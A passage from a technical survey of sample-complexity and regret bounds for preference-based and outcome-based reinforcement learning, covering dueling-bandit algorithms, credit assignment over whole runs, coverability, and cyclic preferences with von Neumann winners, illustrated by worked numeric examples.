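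The obvious correction is to draw the second response from the calibration policy. XPO can be seen as doing this, with the reference model as the calibration policy, but here saturation does make good responses hard to tell apart. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and the reference model produces each of the two good ones only once in 20,000 attempts. The second response is then nearly always the worthless one, and both good responses beat it nearly every time. The learner therefore assigns both the maximum value and chooses between them at random. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

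Li and Yan prove that this failure lasts about 11,000 rounds with a probability of at least 1/64. The loss they guarantee per round is only 0.01, and the failure lasts no longer than the reference model typically needs to produce a good response, so it is short if the reference model is reasonable. Both results are lower bounds for particular ways of choosing pairs, so they don't show that learning from preferences is exponentially harder for every algorithm.

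Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure optimism relative to the latest policy as well. The opponent therefore improves along with the policy, much as in SE-POPO, but is updated every round. The algorithm's regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and only polynomially with the range of rewards. This is the usual √T at β = 0, only slightly worse at β = 0.02, where the exponent is 0.505, and T^(2/3) at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that when β is positive, any algorithm that avoids exponential dependence on the range must have some slowdown of this kind.

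SE-POPO's theorem doesn't contradict this conjecture, because it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. Li and Yan's bound is limited in a different way, because it covers only a single prompt and grows polynomially with the number of possible responses. For a language model, that number is exponential in the length of a response.

### Choosing both options together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues aim at a stronger result, a bound on the total regret for general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps all the reward functions whose logistic loss on the answers so far is close to the minimum. For each pair of options x and x′, it calculates ω(x, x′), the largest disagreement between any two of these functions about the difference in reward. It then picks the pair that maximises

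estimated reward of x + estimated reward of x′ + ω(x, x′).

Suppose the estimates for options A, B and C are 9, 8 and 2, and the uncertainty ω is 1.5 for A against B and 4 for A against C. Adding ω to the two estimates gives 18.5 for A and B, 15 for A and C, and 18 for A against itself, where there is no uncertainty. GINOP therefore chooses A and B, although the uncertainty is larger for A and C. It can choose a pair that includes a poor option only while the uncertainty about that option is large enough to make up for its low estimate.

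This rule also limits the regret in each round. The chosen pair scores at least as high as the truly best option paired with either chosen option. Averaging these two inequalities shows that the average loss of the two chosen options is at most ω. A large loss in a round therefore means the learner was uncertain about the pair it chose, and the judge's answer should reduce that uncertainty.

How quickly the uncertainty falls depends on a new version of the eluder dimension. The usual version compares disagreement on a new input with disagreement on earlier ones, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a proof that it must grow with κ for preference feedback. Their locally sensitive eluder dimension instead measures agreement on earlier pairs by how well a function predicts the judge's answers. On the new pair, it multiplies the squared error in the reward difference by the slope of the logistic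 curve at the true difference. An error of 1 counts as 0.25 if the options are equally good, but only as about 0.00005 if their rewards differ by 10. For linear rewards with d features, the new dimension is about d times a logarithm and does not depend on κ.

The resulting regret bound, up to logarithms, is

√(4T × d_σ × log N) + κ × d_σ² × log N,

where d_σ is the new dimension and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. The 4 is 1 divided by the slope at a difference of zero. As the learner improves, both options approach the best one, so their difference approaches zero, where the curve is steepest and the answers are most informative. For linear rewards the bound becomes d√T + κd³, up to constants and logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound for the problem.

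### Are preferences as efficient as rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude from this result that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. This is true of the leading term, which dominates the bound when T is large enough. But with ten features and a reward range of 10, the second term is about 22 million, and the leading term doesn't match it until T is about five trillion rounds.

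After 100 million rounds, a bound of d√T for direct rewards gives a regret of about 100,000, ignoring constants. GINOP's bound gives about 22 million. The older κd√T gives 2.2 billion, which is more than the learner could lose by choosing the worst option every time. GINOP's guarantee is a large improvement on earlier ones for preferences, but at this range it is still far from the guarantee for rewards. For the first two million rounds or so, it is no better than assuming the maximum loss. With a range of 1, κ is about 5 and the second term of GINOP's bound is only 5,000, so the bound is much closer to the one for rewards.

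Nobody has shown that the second term has to be this large, so its size could be an artifact of the proof. The lower bound that GINOP matches contains no κ, and SE-POPO finds a good final policy with a number of samples polynomial in the range, although under different assumptions.

In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than nearly all the competing algorithms for linear, kernel and neural reward models. (Kernel models fit flexible curves using a measure of similarity between options.) The one competitor with similar regret, MR-LPF, also has a guarantee without κ in the leading term. These results support the way GINOP chooses pairs, but 2,000 rounds are too few to test a bound on what happens as T grows.

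Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in the same month, in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, handles prompts that change from round to round. It first picks the option that looks best, then an opponent that is either promising or uncertain relative to it. The proof splits the rounds by how well the learner predicts the difference between the two options. When the prediction is good, both options must be nearly the best, so the comparison is on the steep part of the curve. The number of other rounds depends on κ but grows only logarithmically with T. For linear rewards between −B and B, the regret bound is d√(BT) + κ²d²B². The second term has κ² where GINOP's has κ. With ten features and a range of 10, this term is about a trillion.

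The same proof shows why the second option in a comparison matters even to a developer who will use only the better of the two. If the first option is the best possible and the second is poor, the loss from the first is zero, but the judge's answer is nearly certain in advance and teaches the learner almost nothing. Counting the losses of both options forces the learner to find a good second option too.

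None of these regret bounds covers running time. For linear and kernel rewards, GINOP takes about as much computation as earlier methods, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient version for general reward classes to future work. In every round, SI-CDB has to find the best-fitting reward function and then search all options and plausible reward functions together. Its guarantee assumes both searches are exact, and the faster approximations that Zhang and colleagues suggest have no such guarantee.

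## Judging whole trajectories instead of single steps

The guarantees for GINOP and SI-CDB cover single-step decisions. In longer tasks, the judge usually compares whole runs, and one comparison doesn't show which steps made one run better. Working out how much each step contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a door has two buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses, with no sign of progress before the last press. A learner who knows nothing else about the lock has to try, on average, half of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sequences. Scoring each run at the end, with 1 for an open door and 0 for a closed one, doesn't shorten this search. Comparisons don't either, because a judge who sees two failed runs can only guess. The judge's mistakes force the learner to repeat comparisons, but this only multiplies their number by a constant, while the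 factor of a million comes from judging only complete runs.

If a light comes on after each correct press, one run reveals the whole sequence, because a press that leaves the light off means the other button was right. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the difference is just as large for a learner with a fixed set of recorded runs, each labeled only by whether every step succeeded. To bring its expected shortfall below 1/8 on every task of this kind, the learner needs at least 2^(H−2) runs, or about 262,000 for 20 steps. This holds even if the recorded runs contain the right action at each step half the time.

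### When step rewards add up

The search becomes much shorter if a run's utility is the sum of separate rewards for its steps. Suppose each correct press adds 0.05, whatever the other presses are. The learner can then work out each of the 20 presses separately instead of searching through a million sequences. If it receives an exact score at the end of each run, 21 runs are enough, with one as a baseline and 20 that each change a single press.

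Learning from comparisons takes longer because the answers are noisy. If two runs differ in one press, the better run is preferred only 51.2% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner needs about 6,400 comparisons to identify the right button with 98% reliability. Testing each of the 20 presses separately would take 128,000 comparisons. Comparing a random run with its opposite, in which every press is different, is more efficient because each answer carries some information about all 20 presses. About 6,400 comparisons in total then give the same reliability for each press.

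Most of the theory therefore assumes additive rewards. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows scores that are not sums of per-step rewards, but it assumes a parametric model of how the score depends on the whole trajectory.

### Tasks that fit in a table

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks with S states, A actions and values between 0 and 1. The judge can compare whole runs or just the part of each run from some step onwards.

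Their simplest algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state, and it works backwards from the last step. In each state it runs a dueling-bandit algorithm to find the best action, following each tested action with the policy already found for the later steps. Two such runs differ systematically only in the tested action, so any systematic preference between them is due to that action. To keep the total loss below ε, the algorithm can lose about ε/H at each step. This takes about AH²/ε² comparisons per state, or H²SA/ε² in all.

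Without a simulator, the learner must also find its way to each state. Xu and colleagues' algorithm PEPS does this with temporary rewards, as in reward-free exploration. PEPS comes in two versions:

| Method | Comparisons | Steps in the environment (leading term) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a simulator | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| PEPS, equal accuracy in every state | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ |
| PEPS, less accuracy in states that are hard to reach | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
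| Lower bound for any method | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |

Requiring equal accuracy in every state uses fewer comparisons, because the learner stops asking about a state once it has found a good enough action there. But the learner may need many runs to reach a rare state often enough. The other version uses every visit and tolerates larger errors in rare states. With 50 states, five steps per run and ε = 0.1, its leading terms are ten times as large for comparisons and one-fiftieth as large for steps.

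However, both step bounds for PEPS also contain a term of S⁴AH³/ε. With two actions, this term is about 16 billion in the example, far more than the leading terms of 625 million and 12.5 million. The saving in steps therefore appears in the bounds only when ε is below about 1/S, or 0.02 here.

The lower bounds carry over from learning with numeric rewards, so they don't show that comparisons are harder. The best upper bound that Xu and colleagues cite for numeric step rewards is H²SA/ε² runs, the same as their best bound on the number of comparisons.

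These results assume that if one policy has a higher value than another, its runs win more than half of their comparisons against the other's, by a margin proportional to the difference in value. This assumption can fail when a policy's reward varies from run to run. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. A judge that always prefers the run with the higher reward will choose the second policy's run 90% of the time, although the first policy's value is ten times as high. The assumption holds for a linear link function, but it can fail slightly when the judge applies the Bradley-Terry model to individual runs. For example, a 10.5% chance of earning 1 has a higher value than a certain 0.1, but under that model it wins only 49.98% of comparisons.

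### Coverability

Bounds that grow with S are useless when the states are camera images or pieces of text. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* replaces the number of states and actions with coverability, which measures how different the situations are that different policies can reach. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a policy π visits state s and takes action a at step h, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of the same pair in some fixed distribution for that step. Then

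C_cov = min over μ of [max over π, h, s and a of d(s, a)/μ(s, a)].

In other words, no policy visits any state-action pair more than C_cov times as often as that pair appears in data drawn from the best possible fixed distributions.

If a task has one state per step and two actions, μ can give each action probability 1/2, so C_cov is 2. A learner that sees the delivery cart only through a camera may face billions of different images, but if each image depends only on whether the battery is charged or flat, C_cov is at most 4 (two conditions times two actions). C_cov is much larger for the door without a light. Its last press earns a reward only after 19 correct ones, so the reward is a sum of step rewards only if the state records all earlier presses. There are then 2^20 pairs of state and action at the last step, and a deterministic policy reaches just one of them, so C_cov is 2^20.

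The algorithm in the paper uses two sets of candidates. One contains reward functions for single steps. The other contains value functions, which give the total reward the learner can expect from a state and action onwards if it then acts optimally. A correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the average value of the best action in the next state. Each round has three steps:

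1. The algorithm picks the reward function and value function that together give the highest value at the start, minus penalties for contradicting the end-of-run scores and for violating the Bellman equation.
2. It runs the policy that follows this value function H times. In run h, it follows the policy for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy.
3. It adds the H runs and their scores to the data.

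The switching helps with credit assignment. Two policies that switch one step apart differ in a single decision, so the difference between their average scores measures that decision's effect.

If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about C_cov H²/ε² rounds of H runs each, or C_cov H³/ε² runs, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the candidate sets. With C_cov = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3.2 million runs before those factors are included. It is within about a factor of H of the bound for GOLF, a similar algorithm that receives a reward at every step. So when coverability is small, receiving only a total score increases the number of runs needed by little more than this factor. The candidate sets must include the true functions and must also be able to represent the result of applying the Bellman equation to any candidate.

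### Why the learner fits rewards and values together

It would be simpler to fit the rewards first and then look for a good policy. The paper gives a two-step task in which this can fail forever. Both actions at the first step earn the same reward and lead to the same state, where the learner chooses between a and b. There are two candidate reward functions:

| Reward function | First step | a | b | Total with a | Total with b |
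| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner chooses b, every run scores 0.39, which fits both functions perfectly. If the fitting procedure returns the false function, b looks like the better action, so the learner chooses it again and never gets the score of 0.40 that would expose the error. It therefore loses 0.01 in every run.

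The joint method avoids this. Of the combinations that fit the data and satisfy the Bellman equation, the one with the true reward function has the higher starting value, 0.40 compared with 0.39. Once the penalties have ruled out combinations with exaggerated values, the learner tries a and learns that the true function is right.

RLHF usually fits the reward model first, but it doesn't necessarily fail in the same way. The example requires every tie to go to the wrong function and the learner to collect all its data with the policy that looks best. Occasionally trying a random action would correct the mistake.

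The table also shows that end-of-run feedback may not reveal the rewards of single steps, even when it reveals every total. Wu and Sun note the same limit for preference feedback. Not knowing the single-step rewards is harmless in itself, since only totals affect a policy's value. It becomes a problem when a reward function gives correct totals for familiar runs but wrong totals for runs the learner hasn't tried.

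### From end-of-run scores to comparisons

To adapt the algorithm to comparisons, the learner has the judge compare each run with a run of the reference policy, and replaces the squared error in the scores with the logistic loss. The learner also maximises the estimated gain over the reference policy instead of the estimated value, because it could raise the value without limit by adding a constant to every reward, which would not change the predicted comparisons.

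The bound again grows as C_cov H³/ε², but with a constant that depends on the judge. If the judge's answers follow a logistic function of β times the difference in totals, the proof uses the constant 4e^(2β)/β². This is about 30 for β = 1 and about 19 million for β = 10, where comparisons with a fixed reference policy saturate. The constant also grows as β approaches zero and the answers become nearly random.

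Running time is a separate problem, because in each round the algorithm has to solve a maximisation that contains a minimisation, and no efficient general method is known. The paper offers a simpler version for deterministic tasks, where each action leads to one particular next state. The Bellman equation then gives the reward of a step as the value of the action taken minus the value of the best action in the next state. Adding these differences over a run gives the run's total reward, so a value function can predict end-of-run scores without a separate reward function.

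In the two-step example, the true value function gives 0.40 to the first step, 0.20 to a and 0.19 to b. For a run that ends with b, it correctly predicts 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39. The learner picks the value function with the highest starting value among those that predict the scores well, and makes one run per round. This removes the inner minimisation and the requirement that the candidates can represent every Bellman update, but the bound on the number of runs grows with H⁴ instead of H³.

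Text generation is deterministic in this sense because choosing a word appends it to the text. But each state contains all the earlier words, as in the lock that records every press, so coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses.

### When step rewards are exponentially better

When coverability is small, end-of-run scores are nearly as good as step rewards. Some tasks with very large coverability are still easy to learn from step rewards because the rewards have a simple form. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* proves that such a task can be exponentially harder to learn from end-of-run scores.

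The task has two steps, and the learner knows how its actions change the state. At the first step it picks a direction in d-dimensional space from a long list, and the next state records this choice. One direction on the list is the hidden target. Let c be the dot product of the chosen direction and the target, which is 1 if they are the same and smaller otherwise. The rewards are

first step: (1 + c + ReLU(c − 2/3))/3

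second step: (1 − c)/3

total: (2 + ReLU(c − 2/3))/3.

ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Both step rewards are generalized linear functions, meaning that each applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of features, with the target's coordinates as the weights. The directions on the list are far enough apart that c is at most 2/3 for every direction except the target.

With step rewards, the second reward shows how close each choice is to the target, so the learner can fit the d unknown coordinates much as it would fit a linear utility, using about d²/ε² runs. If the learner sees only the total, the two terms in c cancel. Every wrong direction then averages 2/3 and the target averages 7/9, so the learner can't tell from a wrong guess where to look next. This is a ReLU bandit, a one-step problem whose reward is flat until the learner almost hits the target. It is hard because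 the list of possible directions can be exponentially long in d. Ignoring constants, for d = 200 and ε = 0.1 the learner needs about 4 million runs with step rewards and about 4 × 10^17 with totals.

Comparing whole runs doesn't help, because two runs that both miss the target have equal totals. If the judge could compare just the second steps, the answers would depend on c again, and the task would become a linear preference problem. The task is therefore exponentially hard because the judge compares whole runs. This is consistent with the coverability bound, since each direction leads to its own state and C_cov equals the length of the list.

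### Learning from recorded runs

A learner limited to existing data faces a related question about how well the data cover the policy it wants to evaluate. Suppose the recorded runs are 20 steps long and choose each of two actions half the time, and the learner wants to evaluate a policy that always picks the first. At any single step, this policy takes the first action twice as often as the data do, but it produces its complete run of 20 actions about a million times as often. If the error in a fitted reward model grew with the ratio for complete runs, end-of-run labels would be useless for long tasks.

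*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the first kind of ratio is enough. Let C be the largest ratio for any single state and action. By the paper's main lemma, when the learner moves from the recorded runs to those of another policy, the average squared error in predicted totals grows by a factor of at most about H³C. In the example this factor is 16,000 instead of a million, and for 40 steps it is 128,000 instead of 10^12.

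The proof uses the fact that different runs pass through the same states. A reward model could overrate the first half of a run by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3, and the total would still be right. But if it overrates one route into a state by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, no continuation can cancel both errors. The data will contain both routes followed by the same continuations, because the Markov property means that what happens after the state doesn't depend on the route into it. If the totals are accurate, the error before a frequently visited state must therefore be nearly the same for all routes, and the error after it must be nearly the opposite for all continuations. These errors also cancel in the runs of a new policy.

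The learner can therefore fit step rewards to half the recorded runs, use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and pass the completed data to any offline algorithm that requires step rewards. When each run's total reward is between 0 and 1, the filled-in rewards add an error of at most ε if there are about H³C/ε² runs, up to a factor that depends on the number of candidate reward functions. Here C must account for every policy the algorithm might return, although Jia and colleagues also describe cautious methods for which C need only account for the best policy.

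The error bound for comparisons is larger by a factor of V e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. Jia and colleagues call this exponential growth a fundamental feature of the Bradley-Terry model. SE-POPO avoids it by choosing better opponents as it learns, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't change what the judge compared.

The advantage over whole-run coverage also disappears for a language model that treats each word as an action. The state is the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and C at the last word is the ratio for the complete response.

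If the learner can continue a task from any intermediate point, it can produce step-level feedback from final scores. For a mathematical proof, it could complete the argument many times from a given line and count how often the result is correct. The advantage of a step is the average final score after taking it minus the average score from the same point under some fixed policy. Jia and colleagues show that, for any fixed policy, using these advantages as step rewards leads to the same optimal policy as the original rewards. Using the average scores without the subtraction can lead to a worse policy.

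### The price of one label per run

Ren and Xie show how the number of recorded runs needed to learn from end-of-run scores grows with the horizon, H. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits rewards and values together and keeps its estimates pessimistic, because it can't collect more data to correct an overestimate. When each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so that totals can reach H, OPAC needs about H⁴C/ε² runs, where C depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. If totals are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this becomes H²C/ε², which is a factor of H less than Jia and colleagues' bound.

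They also prove that H⁴/ε² runs are necessary in the worst case, even in a task with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in its transitions. A rough calculation explains the power of four. Suppose each label is either 0 or H, like a pass/fail grade, and its average equals the run's true total. The noise in a label is then proportional to H, so n runs let the learner estimate the effect of one action only to within about H/√n. Errors of this size at all H steps add up to H²/√n, and reducing that to ε takes H⁴/ε² runs. With noisy step rewards between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives only H²/ε² for this task. For offline tasks in general, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of H³/ε² with step rewards, and by their account end-of-run labels increase the number of runs needed by a factor of H.

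The bound for comparisons has the same leading dependence on H and C as the bound for scores, but with extra constants for the judge. These constants depend on the slope of the link function over the whole range of totals, from 0 to H, so the two bounds stay close only if the totals stay within a moderate range.

### Regret when the judge compares whole runs

*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (preference-based reinforcement learning), by Mao, Fan and colleagues (ICML 2026), returns to learners that choose their own runs. Its algorithm, RTPQ, learns value functions from comparisons of whole runs. The analysis introduces the dual episodic eluder dimension. Like the ordinary eluder dimension, it measures how hard it is to identify a function in a given class, but it also accounts for the fact that each answer covers a complete run and reveals only a comparison.

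For linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features, this dimension is of order dH. That is also the number of unknown weights if each of the H steps has its own d. Linear rewards avoid the exponential separation because a sum of linear functions is still linear. In the task with the hidden direction, the linear parts cancelled and left only the ReLU term.

The regret bound for linear MDPs over T rounds, up to logarithms, is

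dH√T × max(H^1.5, κ).

Mao and colleagues write the last term as 1 divided by a problem-dependent constant, which corresponds to the slope factor κ if that constant is the link function's smallest slope. They describe the bound as near-optimal compared with numeric rewards, up to factors that depend on the horizon and the problem. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) also studies feedback with one answer per pair of runs, but with kernels in place of linear features.

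The two remaining factors can be large. For 20 steps, H^1.5 is about 89, and κ stays below that as long as the totals of any two runs differ by less than about 4.5. If the totals can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000 and determines the bound. In GINOP's analysis of one-step problems, κ appears in a term that hardly grows with T, but in Mao and colleagues' bound for longer tasks, κ still multiplies √T once it exceeds H^1.5.

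## Preferences that no utility can represent

Most algorithms for comparing whole runs assume that a hidden utility produces the judge's answers. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility fits, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The learner then needs another definition of the best option. Several exist, and they can lead to different choices from the same answers. Finding the best option also takes far more comparisons or computing time under some definitions than under others.

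Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 70%.

### How cycles arise

A single judge who never makes a random mistake can produce a cycle by following a reasonable-looking rule. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a judge who prefers whichever of two robot behaviours is better on at least two of three features, a rule that the mathematician Kenneth May studied in 1954. Take three ways of walking with these scores:

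| Gait | Speed | Stability | Height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on speed and stability, Y beats Z on speed and height, and Z beats X on stability and height. The rule counts the features on which each option wins and ignores the size of the differences. A judge who added up the scores instead would rate all three options equally.

Pooling several people's preferences can also create a cycle, even if each person has a consistent ranking (Condorcet's paradox). If a third of them rank the options A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

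However, pooling consistent rankings can't produce the example's 90%, 60% and 70%. A ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three percentages from pooled rankings can add up to at most 200. The example's percentages add up to 220, so at least 20 people in every 100 have cyclic preferences of their own. In one group of 100 that fits, 30 people rank A > B > C, 10 rank B > C > A, 40 rank C > A > B, and 20 follow something like the best-two-of-three rule.

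### Four definitions of a winner

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Majorities won | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 90% | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 1 | 35% |
| C | 70% | 40% | – | 1 | 55% |

A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. The example has none, because each option loses to one of the others. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. One always exists, but here all three options tie. A Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the other options. In the example, A is the Borda winner.

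A von Neumann winner is a randomised choice that wins at least half the time against every alternative. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C, and subtract one half from each win rate to get a margin. A's margin over B is 0.4, B's over C is 0.1, and C's over A is 0.2. The average margin of the randomised choice is then

against A: 0.2c − 0.4b

against B: 0.4a − 0.1c

against C: 0.1b − 0.2a.

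None of these margins may be negative. Their sum, weighted by a, b and c respectively, is zero because the mixture ties with itself. So if all three probabilities are positive, each margin must be zero. This gives c = 2b and c = 4a, and since the probabilities add up to one, they are 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. None of the probabilities can be zero. If a = 0, for example, the second margin is negative unless c is also zero, but then the mixture always chooses B, which loses to A.

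The Borda winner, A, therefore gets the smallest probability. Its high average comes from beating B by a wide margin, and it loses to C 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair also ranks A first, because it orders options by total wins. A learner that maximised the fitted utility would always choose A.

The Borda winner also depends on which other options are on the list. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's average to 50%, below C's 53%, so C wins instead. The von Neumann winner only splits C's 4/7 probability between the two copies, a property called composition-consistency. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that only the von Neumann winner has both this property and population-consistency, which means that if two groups of judges separately lead to the same randomised choice, they also lead to it when combined.

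When a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the Copeland winner and the von Neumann winner, but it may not be the Borda winner, which is the option with the highest average win rate against the others. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average win rate is 74.5%, compared with 51% for A.

Once the win rates are known, a linear program finds the von Neumann winner in time polynomial in the number of options, whereas finding the best ranking of the same options is NP-hard when the preferences contain cycles.

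### How the target changes the cost

Suppose first that the judge always gives the same answer about a pair, but the answers may form cycles. Procaccia proved in 2008 that finding a Condorcet winner among n options, or showing that none exists, takes exactly 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 options that is 1,989, about twice the 999 that are enough when cycles are impossible. A knockout tournament uses 999 comparisons and leaves one candidate, which the learner must then compare with every option the candidate hasn't yet faced. The candidate has already won at least nine matches, so at most 990 comparisons remain.

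Finding Copeland winners takes far more comparisons than finding a Condorcet winner, because a single defeat rules out a Condorcet winner, but an option with several defeats may still have the most victories and so be a Copeland winner. Dey showed in 2017 that finding the Copeland winners among n options takes a number of comparisons proportional to n² in the worst case. Comparing every pair grows at the same rate, and 1,000 options make 499,500 pairs. Dey's lower bound also covers the bipartisan set, which contains the options to which the von Neumann winner gives positive probability when every majority counts equally, however narrow. If only a few options belong to the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it, the number of comparisons needed falls to nearly proportional to n.

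When answers are noisy and the learner is judged by regret, the Borda winner is the difficult target. A Borda score is an average over all opponents, so the learner must keep comparing good options with bad ones. In the example, a direct comparison of A and C favours C, and only their results against B show that A has the higher average. But each comparison of A with B adds regret, because B's score is 25 percentage points below the best.

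If the learner spends m rounds testing K options against random opponents, it loses an amount proportional to m and estimates each score to within about √(K/m). Acting on those estimates for T rounds loses up to T√(K/m) more. The two losses balance when m is K^(1/3)T^(2/3), so the regret is also roughly this size. Saha, Koren and Mansour proved in 2021 that no algorithm can achieve a better growth rate in their setting, where the win rates may change from round to round. An ordinary bandit algorithm that receives numeric rewards has a regret of about √(KT), even if the rewards change in this way. With ten options and a million rounds, the formulas give about 21,500 for pairwise preferences and 3,200 for numeric rewards.

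This gap between comparisons and rewards is real, but it depends on the choice of target. A learner that aims for the von Neumann winner can return to the √T rate by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, as in Ailon and colleagues' Sparring. If both copies can handle changing rewards, their average choices approach the von Neumann winner. Finding a mixture that no option beats by more than ε then takes on the order of n/ε² comparisons, or about 100,000 for 1,000 options and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dey's n² bound applies to finding the exact set of options, so it doesn't contradict this result.

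### Two copies of the environment

In a sequential task, the options are policies. With rewards, each policy has a value, and the learner looks for the highest one. With cyclic preferences, a policy's win rate depends on its opponent, so the learner looks for the policy with the best guaranteed win rate:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is a game between two players, in which one chooses π and the other chooses π′ to make π do as badly as possible. The two win rates add up to one, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. Both players have the same choices, so the first can guarantee a win rate of at least 50% by randomising. The policy that achieves this is the von Neumann winner.

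Wang and colleagues, who also reduce utility-based comparisons to rewards, describe this game as two independent copies of the environment. Each player acts in one copy without seeing the other, and the judge compares the two runs at the end. In any equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies alone, both players' policies are von Neumann winners.

The von Neumann winner can differ from the policy with the highest value even when the judge has a utility. For example, in the earlier choice between a 10% chance of earning 1 and a certain 0.01, the 0.01 wins most comparisons despite its lower value. Wang and colleagues note that the two definitions agree when the environment is deterministic.

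*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave an early algorithm for this game. The algorithm estimates the environment and the judge's win rates from all the data so far, keeps the policies that may still be nearly optimal, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. Over K rounds, its regret grows like √K, multiplied by a polynomial in the horizon and in the eluder dimensions of the environment and preference models. For linear models, the paper proves a nearly matching lower bound by converting tasks with a single pass/fail label at the end of each run into comparison tasks, so the difficulty behind the bound is also present when learning from those labels.

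Computing time is the problem, because the judge may care about anything in a run, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two states, two actions and five steps from a fixed start, such a policy needs an action for each of 341 possible histories, so there are more than 10^102 deterministic policies. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient even when the states and actions fit in a table.

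The regret in that paper is also a weak measure when preferences are cyclic. It counts how far the von Neumann winner's win rate exceeds one half against each policy the learner runs. In the three-option example, the von Neumann winner beats every option half the time, so a learner that always chose A would have zero regret, even though C beats A 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead use the duality gap, which for a single policy is the best opponent's win rate against it minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. The gap for "always A" is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and only a von Neumann winner has a gap of zero.

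### When only the final state matters

Wang and colleagues found an efficient method for judges who look only at how a run ends, such as someone who inspects a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. Two copies of a learning algorithm act in separate copies of the environment. After each pair of runs, the judge compares the final states. The algorithm that produced the preferred state receives a reward of 1 at its last step, and the other receives 0.

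For each algorithm, the reward for a given final state keeps changing because the opponent keeps changing its policy. This is an adversarial MDP, where the transitions stay the same but an adversary may choose new rewards for every run. Algorithms for adversarial MDPs guarantee that the learner does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy would have. If both sides have this guarantee, neither could have gained much by playing any fixed policy throughout, so their play approximates an equilibrium.

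For S states, A actions and a horizon of H, this takes about S²AH³/ε² runs and comparisons to bring the duality gap below ε, and the computation is efficient. With 20 states, four actions, five steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 20 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general bound is S times the H³SA/ε² runs that the same paper's utility-based method needs in the tabular setting. The extra factor of S comes from the algorithm for adversarial MDPs, which has the same bound when the changing rewards are numeric.

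The slope factor κ doesn't appear in this bound. The learner's objective is a high win rate and it observes wins directly, so it never has to convert a win rate into a difference in utility. One-sided comparisons therefore don't cause the problem here that they caused for the preference-to-reward interface.

The method also works for linear MDPs, but the bound for d features and H steps is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which is about 6 × 10^23 for ten features, five steps and ε = 0.1. For judges whose preferences depend on the whole run, Wang and colleagues adapt the optimistic algorithm OMLE. Under certain conditions on the model classes, it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², but the theorem doesn't bound its running time.

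### Markov decision contests

Colaço Carr and colleagues obtain an efficient exact method by having the judge compare single state-action pairs instead of whole runs. This setting, called a Markov decision contest, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution of starting states, and a preference margin M. For any two state-action pairs z and z′, M(z, z′) is positive if the judge prefers z, and M(z′, z) = −M(z, z′). The margin can be the win rate minus one half, as in the three-option example.

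The task has no end. Each policy π has an occupancy measure x, where x(s, a) is the long-run share of time it spends in state s taking action a. To compare two policies, one picks a random moment from a long run of each and takes the margin between them. The average is

sum over all z and z′ of x(z) x′(z′) M(z, z′),

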